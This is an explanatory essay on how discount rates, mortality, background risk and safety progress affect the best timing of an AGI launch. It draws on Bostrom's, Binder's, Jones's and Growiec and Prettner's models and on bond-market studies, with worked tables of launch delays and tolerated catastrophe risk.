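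If a model measures wellbeing and has its own probability of catastrophe, a modeller who uses the UK rate of 3.5% has to remove the 2 points for growth, since they apply only to consumption. The modeller also has to remove the 1 point for catastrophe, except for any part that covers dangers missing from the rest of the model. If only the other 0.5 points remain, a payoff thirty years away has a weight of 0.86 instead of 0.35.

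Counting mortality twice can cause a larger error, because AGI might change the death rate. In Bostrom's model of lifespans, a successful launch raises life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. Suppose a survey finds that people discount their own future at 3 percent a year, with 2.5 points due to fear of dying and 0.5 to impatience. A modeller who enters the full 3 percent alongside the death rates gets the earlier figures of 18.2 discounted years without AGI and 32.6 after a successful launch. This rate still includes a discount for deaths that a successful AGI would have prevented. With r at the correct 0.5 percent, the figures are 33.3 and 175, and the highest catastrophe probability at which launching now beats never launching rises from 44 percent to 81 percent.

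Including the danger from AI in the discount rate can reverse a model's recommendation. In the earlier example, the catastrophe probability was 20 percent and fell at 10 percent a year, and a planner who discounted the prize at 1 percent preferred waiting to launching at once. If that planner adds 2 percentage points to the rate out of worry about AI, the model recommends launching immediately. The higher rate reduces the value of a delayed prize, even though the danger comes from the launch.

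### Why fear of extinction can discourage prevention

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner conclude that a similar effect occurs in people's own decisions, with those who take extinction seriously becoming less patient. The effect depends on what people believe about the hazard, whatever its true level. Growiec and Prettner expect it to be at least as large as when someone learns that their own life will be shorter, because children can carry on a family after a death but not after extinction.

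For someone who adds up the wellbeing of everyone alive at each date, the discount rate is roughly the extinction risk plus the death rate minus the birth rate. Population growth therefore lowers the rate, and if growth exceeds the extinction risk, later periods get more weight than earlier ones. Someone who cares only about average wellbeing at each date discounts at the extinction risk alone.

To see how the paradox works, suppose a sea wall costs 1 today and saves 2 in fifty years. People who believe the yearly extinction risk is 0.1 percent value the saving at 1.90 and build the wall. If they come to believe the risk is 2 percent, they value the saving at only 0.74 and don't build it. Growiec and Prettner suggest that this effect can reinforce itself, because a society becomes less willing to pay to reduce the risk of extinction as that risk grows.

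They argue that the higher discount rate leads to weaker prevention, but their equations don't include a prevention project. This omission matters because they make an exception for projects that people believe would lower the extinction risk itself. If a project's benefit is the same every year and there is no other discounting, a constant yearly extinction risk of M gives an expected total of 1/M years of benefit. Permanently halving a 2 percent risk therefore adds 50 years of benefit, so prevention can remain attractive when the sea wall doesn't.

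The paradox can still hold despite this exception if a project removes only a fixed amount of the risk. Permanently lowering the yearly risk by 0.05 percentage points adds 1,000 expected years if the risk starts at 0.1 percent, but only 1.3 years if it starts at 2 percent. In the second case, people would probably die from the remaining risk before they gained much from the reduction.

This calculation assumes that the danger stays the same every year, so it doesn't apply to a launch that can fail only once. Suppose the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, so a successful launch leads to 1,000 expected years. Cutting the probability of catastrophe at launch by one percentage point then adds 10 expected years, whether that probability starts at 20 percent or 2 percent. People who come to believe that AGI is more dangerous therefore have as much reason as before to reduce the risk by a given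 amount.

Growiec and Prettner also assume in their policy advice that people can reduce the risk. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, they call for a large and immediate increase in spending on AI safety and alignment research. In *The Paradox of Doom*, they propose institutions that make collective decisions more farsighted, including international coordination on AI safety.

### Reading the rate from bond markets

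A modeller could try to avoid these choices by using the interest rate on safe government bonds. Chow and colleagues make the most direct case that such rates would reveal expectations about transformative AI. They argue that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise if people expected either extinction or growth above 30 percent a year. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and those who expect extinction have no use for savings, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings. In the Ramsey rule, faster growth raises g, while the risk of extinction acts like a higher δ.

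In the forum post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They argued that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

"Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates" compares ten-year interest rates with professional forecasts of growth, using data from up to 89 countries. In the 2023 draft, one extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real rate about 0.6 points higher where inflation-linked bonds were available, and about 0.2 points higher where real rates had to be estimated by subtracting forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields. This agrees with the theory that higher expected growth raises real rates, but growth forecasts explained only 1 to 27 percent of the variation in rates. Applying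 the relationship to growth of 30 percent also means extrapolating far beyond the data.

Chow and colleagues' evidence on extinction is more indirect. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. In the United States, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These cases show that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. But they concern individuals whose lenders and neighbours will survive, and Chow and colleagues accept that lower saving by individuals need not raise interest rates across an economy.

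The theory also allows rates to stay low while AI brings rapid growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues discuss one version of this problem, in which AI leads to new goods that people badly want. An extra dollar may then remain valuable even to the very rich, giving them a reason to keep saving. The same could happen if people care mainly about how their consumption compares with other people's.

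Uncertainty can have an even larger effect. Suppose consumption next year is equally likely to rise by 30 percent or fall by 20 percent, with η at 1 and δ at 1 percent. Average growth is 5 percent, so the simple rule gives a rate of about 6 percent. But savers put more weight on the outcome where they are poorer, and the rate at which they would save neither more nor less is close to zero. A household that owns no AI shares and fears losing its income to AI may be in roughly this position, even if it expects the overall economy to boom.

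Recent evidence from bond markets doesn't fit the simple prediction that expecting AGI sooner raises interest rates. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied US government bonds around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Yields showed no statistically significant change around the other 13.

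If bond prices reflect the average person's prospects, the typical AI model release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the perceived yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, by about 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi show that a lower chance of extreme outcomes can't be the whole explanation, because the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds changed relative to each other, though both would be worthless in those outcomes. They also give explanations under which investors expect faster growth. The gains might go to wealthy people who save most of their income, or higher tax revenue might make government debt safer. They can't tell from their data which of these explanations is right.

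Interest rates in general have meanwhile risen. Many estimates of the US natural rate, the real short-term rate expected once temporary disturbances have passed, have gone up by about one percentage point since 2020. A Reuters columnist attributes much of the pressure on bonds to AI investment, which Goldman Sachs expects to total $7.6 trillion over five years. This mechanism differs from the one Chow and colleagues describe, which works through savers. Companies that borrow to build data centres can push rates up regardless of how much households expect to consume.

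*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) tests whether AI news explains the rise in the natural rate by adding up the changes in four daily estimates of the rate over the three-day windows around AI releases. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points, so the rise must have happened on other days. AI could still be a cause because, as Christensen and Rudebusch note, investors may learn about it gradually from company earnings calls and rumours, which a study of release dates would miss.

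A modeller can still use the market rate for costs that fall before AGI, such as borrowing to pay for a safety programme, because that is the interest the borrower pays. To use it for benefits after AGI, the modeller would have to know whether investors have already priced in explosive growth. If they have, adding 30 percentage points to the rate counts that growth twice. If they haven't, the market rate reflects a future without AGI, and discounting post-AGI consumption at that rate repeats the error of applying a 3 percent rate to an economy that grows at 30 percent.

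## Finding the best launch date for a single decision-maker

Suppose one decision-maker controls the launch of AGI, has no rivals, and knows both today's catastrophe probability and how fast safety work lowers it. The best launch date is when another year of safety work is no longer worth another year's wait. A higher discount rate can move that date in either direction, depending on how much the decision-maker already has to lose.

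### When to stop waiting for a prize

For a prize B on arrival, the value today of a launch at time t is, as before,

(1 − p0·e^(-at)) × e^(-rt) × B

Each year of safety work removes about a·p from the catastrophe probability p. The chance of success, 1 − p, therefore grows at a yearly rate of a·p/(1 − p), while the discount factor shrinks at rate r. Waiting raises the value of the launch as long as

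a·p/(1 − p) > r

In words, the decision-maker should wait while the chance of survival grows faster than the discount rate. That growth slows as the danger recedes, because cutting a small risk by a tenth adds little to the chance of success. Setting the two sides equal gives the risk at launch, the catastrophe probability at which to stop waiting:

p* = r/(r + a)

The wait is the time that safety work needs to bring the risk down from p0 to p*:

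t* = (1/a) × ln(p0/p*)

If today's risk is already at or below p*, the best date is now.

Suppose the catastrophe probability is 50 percent today and falls by 10 percent each year. The continuous rate a is then −ln(0.9), or 0.105. An immediate launch is worth 0.50 of the prize.

| Discount rate | Risk at launch | Best wait | Value today, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.9 percent | 38 years | 0.95 |
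| 1 percent | 8.7 percent | 17 years | 0.77 |
| 3 percent | 22 percent | 8 years | 0.62 |
| 10 percent | 49 percent | 0.3 years | 0.50 |

With this payoff, a more impatient planner always prefers an earlier launch. A planner who discounts at 10 percent accepts a risk more than fifty times as high as one who discounts at 0.1 percent, even though both have the same beliefs about the technology.

Today's risk affects how long the decision-maker should wait, but not the level of risk at which it's best to launch. Starting from a risk of 80 percent instead of 50 percent adds about four and a half years to the wait at every discount rate in the table, because safety work takes that long to reduce the risk from 80 to 50 percent.

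Small errors in the launch date lose little value, because near the best date the safety gained by waiting longer and the value lost to discounting nearly cancel. At a 3 percent discount rate, launching after 5 years is worth 0.607 of the prize and launching after 10 years is worth 0.612, compared with 0.617 at the best date.

At a discount rate of zero, p* is zero and it is never time to launch under the formula, because waiting another year always adds some safety and has no downside in this model. A planner who rejects impatience on ethical grounds therefore needs to include some other downside of delay to get a launch date.

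### Background risk in place of impatience

The chance that something else destroys humanity first is one such cost. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs a "state risk", which humanity faces every year that it remains vulnerable, against the "transition risk" of deploying a superintelligent system. Deployment, if it succeeds, ends the state risk. With a constant background hazard h, the chance of surviving both is

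e^(-ht) × (1 − p0·e^(-at))

This is the formula for the prize with h in place of r, so the risk at launch is h/(h + a). In Binder's example, the background extinction risk (h) is 0.1 percent a year and the deployment risk falls by 10 percent a year (a). A planner with no impatience should then launch once the deployment risk has fallen to about 1 percent. If that risk starts at 50 percent, the wait is 38 years, during which the background risk adds up to a 3.7 percent chance of extinction.

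McAleese argues that delay tends to lower total risk only if the danger from AI is high relative to all the others, but the speed of safety progress matters as much as the size of the two dangers. A year's delay lowers total risk if a·p/(1 − p) is greater than h, where p is the risk from launching now, a is the yearly rate at which that risk falls, and h is the yearly risk from other dangers. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, and the chance of one from AI at one in ten. Spread evenly, the other dangers come to about 0.08 percent a year. If a launch today carried a 10 percent risk that fell by a tenth each year, the chance of surviving it would grow by 1.2 percent in the first year, and the best wait would be 25 years. If the same risk fell by only 0.5 percent each year, the chance of surviving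 would grow by 0.06 percent, which is less than the yearly risk from other dangers, so the planner should launch at once.

All of this assumes that a safe superintelligence removes the background risk. To the extent that it doesn't, people gain less by reaching it early, and the planner has less reason to hurry.

### Counting the lives people would risk

Bostrom's model of lifespans also counts the life that a launch puts at risk. As before, the yearly hazard of death is m0 = 1/40 before a successful launch and m1 = 1/1400 after it, the quality of a year of life is q0 before and q1 after, and the value of life after a successful launch is L1 = q1/(m1 + r).

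Consider one more year of waiting. People get a year of present life, worth q0. Safety work lowers the chance of losing L1 by a·p, which is worth a·p·L1. Against that, death and discounting together take a share m0 + r of the value of a successful launch, which is (1 − p)·L1. At the best date, the gains equal the loss:

q0 + a·p·L1 = (m0 + r)(1 − p)·L1

Dividing by L1 turns the first term into (q0/q1)(m1 + r), and solving for p gives

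p* = [(m0 + r) − (q0/q1)(m1 + r)] / (m0 + r + a)

At a 3 percent discount rate, with life equally good before and after AGI and a risk that falls by 10 percent each year, p* is 15 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the wait is 11.3 years.

If life after AGI were infinitely good, the term with q0/q1 would vanish and p* would be (m0 + r)/(m0 + r + a). This is the rule for a prize, with mortality added to the discount rate. Here it gives a p* of 34 percent and a wait of 3.6 years, so counting present life adds nearly eight years. Even an infinitely large prize would not justify launching however high the risk. Bostrom notes that making life after AGI 1,000 or 10,000 times better would change little compared with more modest improvements, because by then the aim is simply to reach AGI alive.

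### When impatience delays AGI

The table shows the best wait before launch in Bostrom's model, calculated from his formulas, for a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent each year. The results match his own tables wherever they cover the same case.

| Discount rate | Life after AGI equally good | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 years | 9.2 years | 9.1 years |
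| 1.5 percent | 10.4 years | 7.7 years | 6.0 years |
| 3 percent | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 4.1 years |
| 5 percent | 12.5 years | 5.7 years | 2.4 years |

With equal quality, a more impatient planner waits longer, and with doubled quality the same planner launches sooner. Bostrom describes this change of direction in words. Differentiating p* with respect to r shows exactly where it happens. A higher discount rate brings the launch forward only if

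q1/q0 > 1 + (m0 − m1)/a

which is about 1.23 here. Both r and p0 drop out of the condition, so the direction is the same at every discount rate and for every starting risk that makes waiting worthwhile.

The reason is easiest to see in the balance after dividing by L1:

(q0/q1)(m1 + r) + a·p = (m0 + r)(1 − p)

Raising r by one percentage point adds q0/q1 points to the left side, the case for waiting, because the present year is worth more compared with the long life to come. It adds 1 − p points to the right side, because delay loses more of the value of a successful launch. Impatience therefore delays AGI if q0/q1 is greater than the chance of success at launch. With equal quality the ratio is 1, so impatience delays AGI unless success is certain. With doubled quality the ratio is 0.5, well below a chance of success of about 75 percent, so impatience brings the launch forward.

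When safety progress is slow, a higher discount rate can again delay the launch, because the planner accepts a higher risk at launch. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, life after AGI has to be about 3.4 times as good as life before it for a higher discount rate to favour an earlier launch. Bostrom's tables include a case where AGI doubles the quality of life and the starting risk is 80 percent. Raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent then lengthens the wait from 21.9 to 31.4 years if the risk falls by 1 percent a year, but shortens it from 12.2 to 10.1 years if the risk falls by 10 percent a year.

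Bostrom also writes that people with higher discount rates should, other things equal, prefer earlier launch dates. In his model, this holds only above the threshold. He expects life after AGI to be far better than life now, which would put most cases above it. But a reader who expects life after AGI to be longer and no better should conclude that higher discount rates favor later launch dates.

### When the discount rate hardly matters

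How much the discount rate matters depends on how fast safety improves. These are Bostrom's waits before launch, assuming a starting risk of 50 percent and equal quality of life.

| Yearly fall in risk | No discounting | 1.5 percent | 3 percent | 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Never | Never |
| 0.1 percent | Launch now | Launch now | 142 years | 448 years |
| 1 percent | Launch now | 3.0 years | 29 years | 56 years |
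| 10 percent | 9.4 years | 10.4 years | 11.3 years | 12.5 years |
| 50 percent | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 4.0 years |
| 90 percent | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

If safety work halves the risk every year, the planner waits about four years at any of these discount rates, because most of the risk is gone before discounting has much effect. If progress is very slow, the discount rate determines whether the planner launches immediately or waits 142 years. At Bostrom's death rate, only about 3 percent of people alive today would live to see a launch that late, so for them the wait is close to a permanent ban.

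Faster progress doesn't always shorten the wait, as reading down a column shows. Without discounting, the planner launches at once if the risk falls by 1 percent a year, because waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the delay. The planner waits 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10 percent a year and 1.7 years if it falls by 90 percent.

Other assumptions can matter more than the discount rate. Without discounting, launching now beats never launching at any risk below 97 percent. Bostrom also considers a case in which AGI extends remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, which lowers that limit to 33 percent. Using the same 60 years in the timing formula, with a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 19.5 years. Raising the discount rate from zero to 5 percent lengthened it by only three years.

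The wait also depends on whose life is at stake. At a 3 percent discount rate and equal quality, the formula gives a wait of 1.6 years for a person with 10 years left and 14.8 years for a person with 60 years left. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people should generally want AGI sooner, and that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should move faster. He rejects the view that life has little further value after about seventy, which would favour the young and a later date, because the hardships that now make old age unattractive would be gone.

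He then allows for people's dislike of gambling with their lives. In his middle case, the value of a lifetime rises with the power 0.74 of its discounted, quality-adjusted length, so doubling that length multiplies the value by only 1.67. With doubled quality and a 3 percent discount rate, the best wait increases from 6.7 to 8.4 years when the starting risk is 50 percent. When the starting risk is 20 percent, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting about a year.

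### A short pause once AGI exists

So far we have assumed that the planner can launch at any time and that safety improves at a steady pace. Bostrom's two-phase model drops both assumptions. In the first phase, nobody can build AGI, and researchers can study only its predecessors. The second phase begins when AGI is ready to deploy, and researchers can then test the real system and use it to help with safety work.

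He assumes that the risk falls quickly at the start of the second phase but soon falls more slowly. It falls at 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, at 25 percent a year for the next year, at 5 or 10 percent a year for five more years, and at 2 percent a year after that. The first 16 months remove almost half of the risk, so a system that would have been 50 percent likely to cause a catastrophe on the first day is 26 percent likely to cause one by the end of that period.

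Many of the best pauses in this model last 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, which is when safety progress slows. The formula for p* gives the risk at which the planner should launch, and this threshold rises when progress slows. With a starting risk of 50 percent, AGI that is ready now, doubled quality, a 3 percent discount rate and no risk aversion, the planner should wait until the risk reaches 12 percent while it is falling by 25 percent a year. Once it is falling by only 5 percent a year, the planner should launch at any risk below 37 percent. That slowdown comes after 1.3 years, when the risk is 26 percent, so the planner should launch then. Because the slowdown is so sharp, the best launch date is the same at every discount rate from zero to 5 percent.

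The discount rate matters again if few people die while they wait. Bostrom considers a medical breakthrough that lowers mortality to 1/1400 a year as soon as AGI is ready. These are the pauses he calculates for when AGI is ready now and the third stage of progress runs at 5 percent a year.

| Starting risk | Discount rate of 3 percent | Discount rate of 1.5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
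| 50 percent | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80 percent | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |
| 99 percent | 26.4 years | 43.0 years |

With mortality this low, discounting is the main reason not to delay, so halving the discount rate makes the planner far more willing to wait. This fits the condition for the change of direction, because when m0 equals m1 the threshold is 1, and any improvement in quality of life makes impatience favour an earlier launch.

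If the planner can also speed up the first phase, doing so is often optimal in the model. Suppose AGI is ten years away, the risk starts at 50 percent, and safety work lowers it by 5 percent a year until AGI exists. Bostrom's best plan is then to skip the ten years entirely, if possible, and pause for 1.3 years with the finished system, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The probability of catastrophe at launch is 26 percent, compared with 16 percent if AGI had arrived on time and the planner had paused for just as long. The plan therefore accepts ten more percentage points of risk to launch ten years sooner. It also depends on the rapid safety gains after AGI being just as large when researchers have had no time to prepare, which nobody can check in advance.

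A fixed launch date is a poor plan if the planner doesn't know how dangerous the system is. Bostrom adds tests to a model in which the initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven levels between 1 and 99 percent. Each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, researchers run a test, and the system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. The planner launches sooner after passes and later after failures. In one scenario with AGI five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 percent. In another scenario with AGI ready now, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk at launch from 15.4 to 16.9 percent, because the planner no longer waits as long for systems that look safe.

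Real pauses may not lower the risk on any such schedule. Bostrom warns that computing hardware and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends, or that development could move to less careful countries. Either would mean a low or even negative a in the formula, which would remove the reason to wait.

### Objections to counting only people alive today

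The most disputed assumption in Bostrom's model is that only existing people count. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom finds this especially striking because Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. He worries that policymakers will take the results literally, and points out that launching at once is sometimes the best choice in the model even with a 95 percent chance of catastrophe. But in the basic model, this happens only when safety work achieves nothing and the planner doesn't discount. If the risk falls by even 0.1 percent a year, the best choice is to wait 17 years. If safety work achieves nothing but the discount rate is 1.5 percent, the best choice is never to launch.

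A second complaint is that people alive today care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. In the discussion under Bostrom's post, Jan Kulveit objected that the model leaves out their wishes for happy children, for the world not to end, and for a world they can understand. Haggstrom adds that it leaves out his own concern for future generations. Bostrom accepts that people have such preferences, but replies that concern for children favours a later launch while concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, and that he had left the wish to avoid extinction for a separate analysis. He defends the narrow view as one component of a more plausible ethics, and thinks it is worth working out before combining it with the other components.

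Another commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally, and spend far more on amenities for the living than on nuclear waste or the climate. The commenter agreed that governments care less about future people, but said that caring less is far from being indifferent to extinction. Another participant doubted that concern about extinction outweighs people's interest in their own and their parents' lives. He cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not treat human extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way.

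Bostrom's balance can be used to calculate how much people would have to care about humanity's future for waiting to be better. Suppose each person also values humanity's survival after their own death as much as F discounted years of their present life. A year of waiting then gains a further a·p·F. If AGI would double quality of life, the discount rate is 3 percent, and the risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the model without this term favors launching now. With the term, waiting is better once F exceeds 23 years. The rest of a person's own life without AGI is worth 18 discounted years, so people would have to value humanity's future about 1.3 times as much as their own. If the risk is 5 percent, they would have to value it more than 21 times as much. A mild concern for posterity therefore doesn't change the result in these cases, but someone who counts each future life equally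 would easily pass both thresholds if the future is long and populous.

Haggstrom's remaining objection is that a launch should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he says the paper never mentions consent. Bostrom replied to a similar point from Kulveit that a surgeon's patient makes the final decision but still benefits from an analysis of the odds. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Haggstrom, because a patient risks only their own life, while whoever launches AGI also risks the lives of people who would have refused.

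### When future generations count

Bostrom himself had set out the opposite view in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), which counts everyone who might ever live. Every year of delay wastes resources that could have supported enormous numbers of people, but because those resources will last for billions of years, a delay uses up only a tiny fraction of them, while extinction loses them all. Bostrom estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He now summarises the result as showing that even very long delays can be best in theory if they lower existential risk.

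The planner can find the launch date with the rule for a prize, replacing r with the fraction of the future lost to a year's delay. If the future lasts a billion years, that fraction is about one billionth. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its current value each year, the planner should wait 169 years, until the risk is about one in a hundred million. A delay of ten million years would be acceptable if it reduced the risk by one percentage point, but steady progress removes nearly all of the danger long before then.

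The philosopher David Thorstad disputes how much the far future adds. According to Harris's *Summary*, Thorstad finds that if existential risks are severe, reducing them is important but not overwhelmingly so, and that the case for reducing them is stronger when the risk is lower. A civilisation that survives AGI but still faces great danger from other sources can't expect a very long future, so less is lost if the launch fails. This weakens the claim that future generations must outweigh everyone alive today.

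Background risk affects the launch date more than the wasted resources do. Adding Binder's risk of 0.1 percent a year shortens the wait from 169 years to 38. Even a planner who cares about all future generations and has no impatience would launch within a few decades, because humanity might not survive a longer wait.

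## Weighing faster economic growth against extinction risk

Growth economists assume that AI speeds up economic growth, so its benefits start small and build up over decades. Extinction removes all consumption from the day it happens. A higher discount rate shrinks later effects more than earlier ones, so it favours caution if the danger comes at the start and the gains build up later, and adoption if the gains come first.

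The timing that matters is when wellbeing rises, which can differ from when consumption rises. The difference depends on η from the Ramsey rule (written γ or θ in some papers). With log utility, where η is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When η is above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit, however much consumption grows.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an AI that raises consumption at a rate g and carries a yearly extinction risk h for as long as it runs. A planner chooses the number of years, T. In the simplest version all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors then consume the same amount, c, for ever. The planner maximises

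e^(-hT) × u(c)/r, where c = c0·e^(gT)

Here u(c) is the wellbeing a person gets each year from consuming c. The discount rate r divides the whole expression, so it does not affect the best T.

The planner runs the AI until a year of life is worth g/h years of consumption. Jones puts the current value of a year of life at 6 years of consumption, because Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. With growth of 10 percent and a risk of 1 percent, g/h is 10, so the planner runs the AI until the value rises to 10. How long that takes depends on η.

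| η | Years of AI | Consumption afterwards | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2 percent |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent, g/h falls to 5, and the planner doesn't switch the AI on at any of these values of η. Jones chose both risk figures only for illustration, so the table shows how sensitive the answer is and can't serve as a recommendation.

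The rule also gives different answers for rich and poor people, because life is worth fewer years of consumption to someone who consumes little. With log utility and a 2 percent risk, a person who consumes less than about $15,000 a year would still want to run the AI for a while.

Economists disagree about η. Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, calculates an η of only 0.3 to 0.8 from studies of how much more people will pay to avoid a risk of death as their incomes rise. With η at 0.5, Jones's planner would never switch the AI off. Each extra year of running it would eventually raise survivors' wellbeing by about 5 percent and lower the chance of survival by only 1 or 2 percent, so the planner would keep it running even as extinction became almost certain. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, and most of the estimates of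 individual risk aversion they cite support this.

### When growth continues without AI

The discount rate still cancels out if growth and risk happen year by year, provided consumption stays level once the AI is turned off. This is because the gain and the risk both apply to every later year, as they do for the firms that could stop developing AI and keep their current profits.

The discount rate starts to matter if the economy also grows without AI, at a rate g0. With log utility, another year of AI adds (g − g0)/r to later wellbeing. But extinction would now also destroy the ordinary growth still to come. Setting the gain equal to the expected loss gives the level of consumption, c*, at which to switch off:

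ln(c*/c0) = (g − g0)/h − 6 − g0/r

The last term is larger for patient planners, so they stop sooner. With ordinary growth of 2 percent, AI growth of 10 percent and a 1 percent yearly extinction risk, the best running times are as follows.

| Discount rate | Years of AI | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0 | 0 |
| 2 percent | 10 | 10 percent |
| 3 percent | 13 | 12 percent |
| 5 percent | 16 | 15 percent |
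| 10 percent | 18 | 16 percent |

A more impatient planner is more willing to adopt the AI here because, with log utility, a temporary boom raises wellbeing by a fixed amount from then on, while the wellbeing that extinction would destroy keeps growing. When η is 2, the planner is far more careful and switches the AI on only if the discount rate is above 7 percent.

### Adopting AI for good

In Jones's second model, adoption is permanent. It raises growth from 2 to 10 percent for ever, but humanity faces a single risk of extinction on the day of adoption. The discount rate is pure time preference plus the death rate minus the birth rate, which comes to 2 percent in his calibration. If U0 is total discounted wellbeing without AI and U1 is the total after a successful adoption, the planner adopts when the risk is below

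p* = 1 − U0/U1

This cutoff is the share of post-adoption wellbeing that comes from AI. A higher discount rate gives more weight to early years, so it lowers the cutoff if AI's share of wellbeing rises over time and raises it if the share falls. The table gives that share in particular years, using Jones's figures. The last column shows a singularity, where consumption in his model becomes infinite immediately.

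| Years after adoption | Log utility | η = 2 | Singularity, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 percent | 7 percent | 12 percent |
| 20 | 20 percent | 8 percent | 10 percent |
| 50 | 36 percent | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| 100 | 50 percent | 2 percent | 2 percent |

With log utility, the benefit of faster growth keeps increasing, so a risk taken early brings gains that come late. With η at 2, wellbeing is 6 today and has a ceiling of 7. AI brings people close to that ceiling within a few decades, but ordinary growth eventually does too, so AI's advantage over ordinary growth peaks and then shrinks. With a singularity, the full benefit arrives on the first day, so the advantage is largest then and shrinks afterward.

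The tolerated risk follows these patterns when the discount rate changes.

| Discount rate | Log utility | η = 2 | Singularity, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 62 percent | 2.2 percent | 2.9 percent |
| 1 percent | 50 percent | 3.5 percent | 4.8 percent |
| 2 percent | 36 percent | 4.9 percent | 7.1 percent |
| 5 percent | 20 percent | 5.7 percent | 10.2 percent |
| 10 percent | 11 percent | 5.1 percent | 11.9 percent |

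A higher discount rate thus makes the planner more cautious with log utility, but more willing to adopt AI when η is 2 and growth takes the form of a singularity. When η is 2 and growth is 10 percent, raising the discount rate favours adoption up to a rate of about 5 percent. Above that, the planner discounts even the gains of the first twenty years so heavily that the tolerated risk falls again.

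If AI also halves the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, Jones finds that the cutoff for tolerated risk with η at 2 rises from 4.9 to 29 percent. Extra years of life don't lose value as people get richer, so the ceiling on utility from consumption matters less. Bostrom's model of lifespans counts the same kind of benefit.

Jones then lowers pure time preference minus the birth rate from 1 percent to −0.45 percent. With a singularity and η at 2, the extinction-risk cutoff falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI leaves mortality unchanged, but rises from 30 to 91 percent if AI halves it. The 91 percent cutoff is so high because halving mortality lowers the total discount rate from 0.55 to 0.05 percent, which makes the discounted future about eleven times as large with AI as without it.

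Part of this effect comes from population growth. The birth rate is constant in the model, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler case from Jones, the number of births is fixed, lifespans double and the planner does not discount the future. The population eventually doubles, and a planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing accepts an extinction risk of up to 50 percent. A planner who cares about average wellbeing at each date would not have this reason to accept the risk.

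All these cutoffs assume that a 10 percent chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the risk they tolerate.

### When waiting makes AI safer

Jones's planner must adopt AI immediately or never, and he notes that it may be better to wait if the risk can be lowered. Suppose a planner with log utility faces a 20 percent risk of extinction at adoption, and safety work cuts that risk by a tenth each year. The planner should adopt once the risk p has fallen to the point where

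p/(1 − p) = (g − g0)/[r·u + a(u + g/r)]

Here a is the rate of safety progress and u is current yearly wellbeing, which starts at 6 and rises slowly with ordinary growth.

| Discount rate | Tolerated risk if waiting is useless | Risk at launch if safety improves | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 62 percent | 2.8 percent | 19 years |
| 1 percent | 50 percent | 4.3 percent | 15 years |
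| 3 percent | 29 percent | 6.3 percent | 11 years |
| 5 percent | 20 percent | 6.4 percent | 11 years |
| 10 percent | 11 percent | 5.4 percent | 12 years |

When waiting reduces the risk, the most patient planner waits longest, although the same planner would accept the biggest gamble if waiting were useless. Post-AGI growth is worth the most to this planner, and so is each reduction in the chance of losing it, an effect represented by the term a·g/r in the formula. At high discount rates the term r·u matters more, because the gains from growth come too late to justify risking the present. At discount rates between 3 and 10 percent, the two effects nearly cancel, and the best wait varies by little more than a year.

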